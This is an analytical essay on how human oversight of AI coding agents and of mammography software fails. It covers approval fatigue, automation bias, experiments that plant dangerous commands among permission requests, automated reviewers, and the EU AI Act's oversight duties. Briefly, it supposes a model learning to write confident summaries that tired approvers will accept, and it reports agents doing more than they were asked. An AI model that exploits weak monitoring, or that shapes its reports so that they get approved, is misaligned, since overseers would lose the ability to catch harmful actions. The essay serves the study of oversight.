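Raters often choose the better of two answers, so their threshold matters little, but lapses in attention still matter. If a rater picks at random on a tenth of the pairs, an answer that attentive raters prefer 80% of the time will win 77% of the time (0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50), so it still comes out ahead. Lapses would do more harm if the rater stopped reading and always picked the longer answer, because every lapse would then push training toward longer answers.

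People who approve an agent's actions can look again after a lapse in attention, as can people who read mammograms or check finished work, but they have less reason to. An approval request interrupts their own work, and they usually want the task finished, whereas a radiologist has no comparable stake in clearing a mammogram.

### The argument that oversight wears out the overseer

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automated system can do, the less its human operator practises the work and follows what is going on. This leaves the operator least prepared when something goes wrong and they have to step in.

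Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that approval fatigue sets in within a session and people stop reading requests closely. Over months, people who leave the work to an agent may lose the skill they need to judge that work, and newcomers may never acquire it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, a model could also learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that a tired person will accept.

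Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, is a separate problem from fatigue. It can affect the first request of the day, so a break is unlikely to fix it. An agent that requests approval is also suggesting that the action is reasonable. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

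The paper is a position paper and reports no new measurements. Some of its evidence is indirect. For example, it cites initial findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity, but this does not show that they would approve harmful actions more often. The paper also relies on developers' own accounts of how dull it is to supervise an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, whereas with an agent they are asked to authorise a step in a plan already under way. They accept that better tools would help, but doubt that tools alone can make up for long sessions or approvers who lack the necessary expertise.

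Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the coding tool Cursor, write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, but they give no measurements. These accounts make approval fatigue plausible but don't show how many harmful actions reviewers approve because of it.

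### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct measurement, from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The company has an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

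Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This looks like a steep vigilance decrement, but the cause is uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the quickest to approve all along. Testers also had good reason to expect another safe request after seeing 50 of them. Anthropic doesn't report the testers' false-alarm rate, which would have helped narrow down the cause.

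Time in the session explains only a small part of the misses. If testers had refused 17% of the dangerous commands throughout the session, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143 and missed 874 instead of 910. Most testers were therefore approving commands without adequate scrutiny from early on, and more frequent breaks would have changed little. The testers may have been less careful than developers whose own files are at risk.

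People do much better when judging requests is their only task. Yan's participants stopped about 60% of the actions that went too far. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game, played about 40,000 times, in which players caught roughly two-thirds of the threats. According to TechFeed, about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players missed more of them later in a session. Players also readily refused safe commands, and 45% blocked one that only cleared a folder of build output. The high share of threats probably led players to catch more threats but also to block more safe commands.

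### What a high approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic, which suggests that many are clicking reflexively. But a careful user would approve nearly everything too. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and an alert user refuses 80% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. The share of actions this user refuses is

0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.02 = 0.021

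so the approval rate is 97.9%. Someone who refused 3% of requests at random would have a rate of 97%. The approval rate is therefore almost useless as a measure of attention unless we also know how many requests deserved refusal.

Changes in users' behaviour as they gain experience are more informative, though they also have several explanations. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in production*.

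Anthropic describes the shift towards automatic approval as a "steady accumulation of trust" (reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026), but adds that some users may be adjusting the default settings to their taste. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users have not stopped watching altogether. Perhaps they have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. However, users who have turned off approval requests can object only by interrupting, so more interruptions need not mean closer attention.

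Whether the trust is justified depends on how often the agent does harm and how much, which approval records don't contain.

The problem may be that a request to approve a single action gives reviewers too little to evaluate. For example, reading a shell configuration file is risky only for people who keep passwords or access keys in it, and the request doesn't include that information. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single actions. Users often reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they spotted a danger, so the two rates don't measure the same skill. But the difference does show that these users are willing to say no when they have something they can evaluate.

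*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 user reports of things going wrong and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not explain what the command would do. Because the reports cover failures, they cannot show how often each problem occurs in ordinary use. They do suggest that fatigue and poor requests reinforce each other, because people who face hundreds of requests they cannot judge have little reason to keep reading them.

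### Twice the code and no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, but the share that reversed earlier changes did not rise. That share should have risen soon after output doubled if overloaded reviewers were letting through many more faults.

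Over this period, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Limited time explains these figures better than fatigue does. If total review volume grew 3.1-fold and the share with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, the number of commented reviews rose by about two-thirds. With 1.5 times as many reviewers, each would have written roughly as many as before. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while approvals without comment doubled. Reviewers seem to have kept checking about as many changes carefully as before and approved much of the rest with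 little scrutiny.

The steady share of reversals is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a reversal happens only when someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the whole change. The share therefore doesn't count unnoticed faults, faults that a later change repairs, or code that works but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues looked for repairs and found that, in the next 14 days, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They call this test coarse because they could not see which files the fixes touched.

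The number of reversals can also grow when their share does not. Reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so the share fell. The result also does not measure review quality. It could mean that AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, that the new code had fewer faults, or that human review had never prevented many reversals.

Records from public code repositories suggest that who contributes also matters. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, about 80% of pull requests with no signs of AI use received a review from someone other than their author. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On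 Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. In both cases, the reviewers may have been absent rather than inattentive, a problem that more rest would not solve.

### One harmful action in a thousand

Return to the user who faces 1,000 actions, one of them harmful, with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02. Few real users are likely to do this well. Their expected results are

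catches = 1 × 0.80 = 0.8

false alarms = 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20

share of alarms that are real = 0.8 / (0.8 + 20) ≈ 3.8%

About 25 out of 26 refusals therefore stop something harmless. Each refusal delays the user's work, so the user quickly learns that refusing is usually a mistake. These false alarms happen because so many requests are safe, and they would happen even if the user never tired.

The next table shows the usual remedies applied to the same 1,000 actions. Its figures rest on two assumptions that may not hold: that the harmful action always reaches a person, and that two reviewers make their errors independently.

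| Arrangement | Requests a person sees | Expected catches | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, every action | 1,000 | 0.80 | 20 | 4% |
| 84% fewer requests | 160 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 20% |
| Only irreversible actions | 8 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 85% |
| Only irreversible actions, lower threshold | 8 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 41% |
| Rotation that raises the hit rate to 0.90 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 20 | 4% |
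| Two reviewers, either can stop the action | 1,000 each | 0.96 | 40 | 2% |
| Two reviewers, both must object | 1,000, plus about 21 for the second | 0.64 | 0.4 | 62% |

### Fewer requests, sorted by stakes

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code makes 84% fewer requests for approval when it can act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps its actions away from everything else. A badly configured sandbox doesn't provide that protection. Users can also reduce requests by telling the agent never to ask again about a type of command, but the agent can then do more without review. OpenAI advises users of its coding agent, Codex, to adjust the sandbox first if too many routine actions need review.

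Any method of cutting requests may let the harmful action through unseen. If a share s of harmful actions still reaches the person, and the person's hit rate is h, then

overall hit rate = s × h

Suppose fewer requests raise the reviewer's hit rate from 0.80 to 0.90. The change catches more harm only if more than 89% of harmful actions still reach the reviewer (0.80 / 0.90). In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' refusal rate fell from 17% early on to 5% after 50 requests. If a filter kept them at the early rate, they would stop slightly more dangerous commands than at the later rate, even if the filter let two-thirds of those commands run without review.

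Sorting actions by their stakes makes the choice of which to review less arbitrary. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. It proposes blocking dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in production* reports that 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's data were irreversible, which would be eight of the 1,000.

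With only eight requests to review, the user can be much more suspicious. At the same discrimination (a d′ of about 2.9), a threshold low enough to refuse 20% of harmless actions gives a hit rate of 0.98, with one or two false alarms. The same threshold would produce about 200 false alarms over all 1,000 actions. Even if the sorting sent only 90% of harmful actions to the user, the overall hit rate would be 0.88, higher than the 0.80 from reviewing everything.

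The proposal is a design and includes no test of how well the sorting works. Reversibility can also be hard to judge from a command. Deleting a file is easy to undo if there is a backup, but sending it to a public website is not.

A team can also ask people to approve a whole plan rather than each step, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people can evaluate plans. But an agent's actions may differ from its plan. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents did more than they were asked to do while staying within their permissions, so consequential steps still need their own check.

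### Rotation and second checks

Rotating reviewers doesn't change the number of safe requests, so it can't do much about false alarms. It can help only with the part of the decline that builds up during a session. Based on Anthropic's figures, perfect rotation might have raised the testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands from about 5% to 17%. A new reviewer also has to catch up on the agent's plan and earlier steps, so they may perform worse at first. Rotation makes more sense for people who review requests all day than for someone using an agent for their own work.

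Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and giving reviewers a break, a rotation or retraining when they miss one. But a single miss is weak evidence of fatigue, because even a fully alert reviewer with a hit rate of 0.80 misses one planted error in five. A series of planted errors would be a better guide. The errors can be harmless, as in Anthropic's experiment, where the dangerous commands were only text on a screen.

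A second check can help far more, but only if it misses different things from the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused six that it allowed, so adding their review to the automated check would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%), a gain of less than one percentage point.

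The automated check and the testers also missed the same commands more often than chance would predict. The check allowed 116 commands. If testers had refused 13.6% of these, independently of the check, they would have stopped about 16, but they stopped six. The commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. Multiplying the two miss rates, as the table does to get 0.96, therefore gives too optimistic a result.

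*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of the automated check on ambiguous cases and found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence favours auto mode but is not decisive, because users chose their own mode and the kinds of session that get flagged may differ between the two.

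Other developers have made the same change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex can use a separate agent to approve or deny actions that cross the sandbox boundary. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of conversations lead to at least one interruption. These figures show that people get fewer requests, but they don't measure how many harmful actions get through.

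Automation bias can make a second check less independent. A person who sees that a program has already approved an action may review it less carefully, much as AI prompts can influence a mammogram reader. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the machine's. That is too slow for 1,000 actions but feasible for eight, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For those few actions, it would be sensible to let either reviewer stop the action, because the extra false alarms would add little work.

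### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The text, as consolidated by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

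- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The Article also requires at least two competent people to verify each remote biometric identification separately, such as a face recognised in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

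None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

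Article 14 of the AI Act probably does not cover a developer who lets a coding agent run commands on a laptop, because its scope depends on what a system is used for. Where it does apply, it sets no limit on session length, no schedule of breaks and no minimum hit rate. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness alone may achieve little, since urging Mackworth's observers to be especially attentive did not improve their detections. Whether or not the law requires it, an organisation will have to test its overseers to know whether they would stop a harmful action.

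## Judging cases where the model may see more than the reviewer

An organisation can test its reviewers with planted dangers because it knows the right verdict on each one. When a model reports something that nobody planted and a reviewer disagrees, the organisation has no known answer to check against. The reviewer may be tired, but the model may also be wrong, or it may be using information that no person could see. More rest for the reviewer would not help in either of the last two cases.

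### Four explanations for a rejected report

Suppose that software marks a spot on a mammogram as a likely cancer and the radiologist clears the woman.

*Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammogram that a radiologist read as normal on a particularly busy day. Software later marked an area on it with a 38% likelihood of malignancy, and a biopsy found cancer there. The radiologist may have overlooked the area, and might well have noticed it when fresh.

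The radiologist may instead have noticed the spot and dismissed it because the evidence fell short of their threshold for recalling the patient. Chotai and colleagues call this an interpretation error, and they call it a perception error when the radiologist overlooks the spot.

The sign may also be one that the software can use but a person can't see, however long they look. Or the software may be wrong, and there may be no cancer.

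Each explanation calls for a different response. Shorter sessions or a second reader may help when reviewers overlook targets, and a lower threshold or clearer criteria may help when they notice targets but dismiss them. Targets that reviewers can't see require some other kind of test, and false alarms require a better model.

### Tests that tell them apart

The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. For the first four, reviewers must not know what the model reported. The disputed items also need to be mixed with ordinary ones, or reviewers will learn to expect a target in every item.

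1. Ask the same reviewer to reread the items after a rest. If they now report a target, they probably overlooked it before. Some verdicts change by chance, so the team should also count how often the reviewer switches from "no" to "yes" on undisputed items.
2. Remove any time limit. This helps if the reviewer stopped searching too soon.
3. Ask how suspicious each item looks instead of asking for a yes or no. A reviewer who dismissed a target should rate it above ordinary non-targets, though still below their threshold. If the sign is invisible to them, their ratings for the two kinds of item will look alike.
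4. Give the items to an independent panel, whose members may have different habits and thresholds.
5. Wait for the outcome, such as a later diagnosis.

The third test is stricter when it forces a choice between a disputed item and an ordinary one. Someone who can't see a difference will be right about half the time. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a score of 50% would not rule out a slight ability to tell them apart.

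People can sometimes detect a problem without knowing what they are reacting to. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites a 2016 study by Karla Evans and colleagues in which radiologists could often identify women with cancer from a half-second glimpse, even when they saw only the opposite breast. A radiologist who says "I see nothing there" may therefore still have some information.

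| Test | Overlooked | Dismissed | Invisible | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading after rest | Often reported | Usually still rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Unlimited time | Often reported | Usually still rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Suspicion rating | High on rereading | Raised, but below threshold | Same as for non-targets | Usually same as for non-targets |
| Independent panel | Mostly reported | Divided | Rejected | Mostly rejected |
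| Later outcome | Target | Target | Target | No target |

Only the outcome can show whether the model detected a target that reviewers can't see or made a mistake. Without outcomes, a team that has run the other four tests still can't tell whether the model is better or worse than its reviewers.

### When human labels are the reference standard

Many evaluations skip these tests and treat people's labels as the truth. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items are targets. People find 80 of them and raise no false alarms. A model finds 95, including 78 of the 80 that people found, and raises 10 false alarms. It has made 105 reports, so its precision (the share of its reports that are correct) is

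95 / 105 ≈ 90%

If people's labels count as the truth, the 17 targets that only the model found become false alarms, and its precision appears to be

78 / 105 ≈ 74%

| | True value | Value against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model's precision | 90% | 74% |
| Model's false alarms | 10 | 27 |
| Model's hit rate | 95% | 97.5% |
| People's hit rate | 80% | 100% |

By this standard, no model can look better than the people who made the labels. A perfect model would have an apparent precision of 80%, while a model that copied the labellers' verdicts, including their misses, would score 100%. Fatigue makes the distortion worse. If tired labellers found only 70 targets, and the model found 68 of those, its precision would appear to be 65%, although the model had not changed.

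Asking experts to re-examine the disagreements corrects part of this. Suppose people had overlooked or dismissed 10 of the 17 targets, and the experts recognise all 10. The model's apparent precision rises to 88/105, or 84%. The experts can't see the other seven, so those still count against the model. Three more targets, which both the people and the model missed, are not reviewed because they produced no disagreement.

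### What radiologists find when they look again

Mammography researchers can also check cases that readers cleared, because some of those women later turn out to have cancer. Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due are called interval cancers. Researchers can re-examine the earlier mammogram to see whether the cancer was visible.

In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) gave three radiologists the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers in two Swiss cantons, mixed with 90 normal ones. The radiologists did not know which women had cancer. They would have investigated 37 of the 119 cancers in the final analysis and saw no sufficient reason to investigate the other 82.

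The original verdicts on those 37 suggest that readers dismissed more cancers than they overlooked. At the time of screening, readers had discussed 23 of them at a conference about suspicious cases, and further tests on 15 women had found no cancer. Both original readers had given the lowest possible score in only six cases. Most of these cancers don't fit the label "true perceptual errors", which Chotai and colleagues use for missed cancers that are visible in retrospect.

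Subelack and colleagues also ran commercial AI software on the mammograms. It gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 19 of the 37 cancers that the panel would have investigated, but to only 11 of the other 82 (13.4%), the same percentage as in a comparison group of women without breast cancer. The comparison is rough, because the reference figures came from the software's maker and the women in the two groups may have differed. Still, there is no evidence at this cut-off that the software detected cancers the panel could not see.

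A Norwegian study, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), gives more support to the idea that software can see more than a reviewer. It looked at 120 interval cancers for which a different program had given the earlier mammogram its highest risk score. Four radiologists compared the program's marks with where the cancer later appeared, then judged what had been visible there.

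| What the radiologists saw at the cancer's location | Software marked the right place | Software marked the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious abnormality | 13 | 0 |
| A subtle sign that might not justify recall | 12 | 1 |
| A non-specific sign, recall unlikely | 31 | 7 |
| Nothing they considered abnormal | 37 | 19 |

These radiologists already knew where the cancer was, which made signs easier to find and may exaggerate how many cancers the original readers could have caught. It also strengthens the evidence from cases where they found nothing. They could see no feature on the earlier image for 24 of the 93 correctly marked cancers.

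The software's benefit depends heavily on whether radiologists would act on marks like these. It correctly marked 93 of the 305 interval cancers in the programme's data, or about 30%, but only 25 of those, or 8% of the total, had an obvious or subtle sign. A radiologist who recalls women only for signs they can see would probably catch about 25.

The software's results are weaker with tomosynthesis. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a 2026 review of 46 interval cancers, radiologists judged that 17% had been obvious and 41% had shown nothing. The software marked the right place in 16 cases and a wrong one in 11.

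### Signals that people cannot see

Models can extract information from medical images that specialists do not see. In 2018, Google researchers reported a model that could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, something eye doctors had no known way to do. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, but they could not work out which image features the models used. Both teams could check the predictions against patients' records instead of taking them on trust.

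*Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on cancer. The study covered 281 Norwegian women whose cancers were found at screening and who had also attended the two previous screenings. One AI program placed 43 of these women among the riskiest 10% both four and two years before diagnosis. In 26 of the 43, it had already marked the site of the later cancer four years before diagnosis. Two radiologists who knew the location saw nothing suspicious there in 13 of those 26 cases, and only non-specific signs in another 10. A second program gave similar results.

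Those 13 women are under 5% of the 281, so early detection of this kind was uncommon. The share might be higher if the study had included women who scored high only once, but some marks may have fallen in the right place by chance. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Martiniussen and colleagues estimate that about 93% of the mammograms in the riskiest 10% do not show a cancer, and a radiologist who can't see what the software responded to can't tell which ones do.

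A different test can do so. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the results of ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish randomised trial. Software selected 1,315 women whose predicted risk was high but whose mammograms radiologists had read as clear. The researchers compared women who were offered an MRI scan with women who were not. Over 27 months, screening failed to catch cancer early in 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with MRI. A failure meant an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or cancer in the lymph nodes.

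If the two groups were about the same size, those rates correspond to about 17 women in one and three in the other, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Because the trial had no group of women chosen without AI, it also can't show how much of the benefit came from the selection and how much from MRI. But it shows that a programme can act on a score without anyone having to find the reason for it on the mammogram.

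### Teaching people to see what a model sees

Some signs that reviewers seem unable to see may only be unfamiliar to them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

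The researchers represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activations. They searched for the simplest direction that distinguished positions along a line of play AlphaZero preferred from those along an inferior line. Their 2023 preprint describes two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning another AI program that lacked it got better at a related task after learning it. It also had to be new, meaning it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from a collection of human games.

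Four top grandmasters then solved chess puzzles built around the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and solved a second set of puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the second set. In one position, most strong players would capture a pawn with a rook, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

Four players are too few to say how much people can generally learn this way, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with the puzzles. The filters also removed anything that was hard to teach, so the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Still, the results suggest that before anyone calls a sign invisible, it is worth testing whether reviewers get better at spotting it in new cases after seeing confirmed examples. Radiologists could try this with the early mammograms of women who later developed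 cancer.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, is the main evidence on what happens when radiologists use AI in their daily work, which studies of old images can't show. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced the number of readings by 44%.

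Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The trial met its goal of showing that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI support may therefore have reduced interval cancers by about a third, or not at all.

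The hit rate rose significantly, but it needs careful reading. It is the share of known cancers that screening found, so the number of interval cancers reveals roughly how many cancers screening found in each group:

AI-supported: 82 / (1 − 0.805) − 82 ≈ 338

Standard: 93 / (1 − 0.738) − 93 ≈ 262

Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. The next screening would have found some of them, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have harmed the woman, but they raise the hit rate just as much.

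A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so most of the extra cancers presumably had signs that radiologists accepted once the software marked them. This suggests radiologists would otherwise have overlooked or dismissed those signs. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from a lighter workload.

Larger trials may reduce the uncertainty about interval cancers but probably won't eliminate it. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years. At the rates seen in MASAI, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

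### How triage and prompts change the reader's task

Triage changes how often readers encounter cancer. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have a cancer that radiologists would detect, a prevalence of 0.6%. Software sends the riskiest 30% of mammograms to the radiologists, and these include 97% of the cancers. The new prevalence is

0.6% × 0.97 / 0.30 ≈ 1.9%

The 7,000 mammograms left over contain about two cancers, or one in 3,500. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study with similar figures. The study retrospectively analyzed 30,724 examinations and found that triage could reduce human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

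Readers of the high-risk group might become more willing to recall women, as people in prevalence experiments became more willing to report targets when targets were common. But those experiments compared rates that were much further apart, such as 20% and 50%, so the effect of a change from 0.6% to 1.9% is unknown. The low-risk group is more worrying if a programme still asks someone to read it. Almost every verdict there will be "no", which encourages readers to recall fewer women and lets their attention wander, and any cancers in the group are ones the software has already failed to flag.

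Prompts can influence verdicts more directly. Patterson and Kunar ran four experiments with 152 student volunteers, who each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which had an added cancer. A computer message flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images. The prompts therefore had a d′ of only 0.86, so the students had good reason not to rely on them.

| Message on flagged images | Message on other images | Students |
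|---|---|---|
| "Cancer Present" | None | 39 |
| "Cancer Likely" | None | 39 |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" | 38 |
| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" | 36 |

Students relied on the messages anyway. They raised more false alarms on flagged images and, overall, missed more cancers on unflagged ones. The increase in misses was larger when every image carried a message, probably because an explicit all-clear discouraged people from searching further. It was also larger when the messages used the word "present" rather than "likely".

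The first version nevertheless produced the fewest misses overall, with no clear difference in false alarms. Definite wording made students more dependent on the prompts, but it also made them act on correct ones. Students who saw "Cancer Likely" on some images missed more cancers with the message than without it, a result that remains unexplained. None of the experiments included a group without prompts, so it is unclear whether the prompts helped at all. Modern software is also far more accurate, which makes relying on it less harmful.

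These results matter for finding out why a reviewer and a model disagree, because a verdict the reviewer gives after seeing the model's report is partly the model's. Recording the reviewer's judgement before showing them the report guards against automation bias and preserves the evidence that the tests need. Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory work in which people detected cancers best when they read the mammogram alone before turning on the prompts.

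### Where people see more than the model

A model that disagrees with a person has not necessarily seen more than the person did. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

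The researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so it doesn't show how often models misread ordinary pictures. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But on average they got every answer right, across repeated tries and close variants, in only 86% of question groups. Repeating a question to the model, or asking it slightly differently, is therefore an easy first check on a disputed report.

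Asking a second model is less informative than it seems, because models that share a weakness can agree on a wrong answer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks that people solve by intuition, and attributed 53% of the failures to perception. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Tired reviewers can likewise agree because they miss the same things.

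Medical software also has weaknesses. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) covers patients with previous breast surgery or markers left in the breast after a biopsy. Among 18 cancers that appeared after a clear screening, the software had marked the right place in three and a different part of the breast in seven. Scars and metal clips change how a breast looks in an image, and a radiologist who knows the patient's history can allow for them.

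### Checks that do not depend on human attention

If neither the reviewer nor the model is reliable enough, the best solution is a check that works however tired people are. Outcomes provide such a check, as in mammography, though a cancer that never causes symptoms may never be found.

Mathematics has a much stronger check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the language Lean. Kelly and colleagues contrast models' failures on easy pictures with their success on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), the proof consisted of 17 million lines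 of Lean.

Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis and would certainly have lapses, while the computer has none. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that they certified the proof the next day. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses only accepted axioms, but both checks take a tiny fraction of the reading.

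The nearest equivalent for features inside a model is an intervention. Suppose a feature is thought to make the model refuse harmful requests. Researchers can set the feature to zero, run thousands of requests, and count refusals. If the explanation is right, the model should refuse fewer harmful requests and treat harmless ones much as before. Researchers can also switch off randomly chosen features to see how much change to expect from any disturbance. A computer can do all the counting if refusals are easy to recognise.

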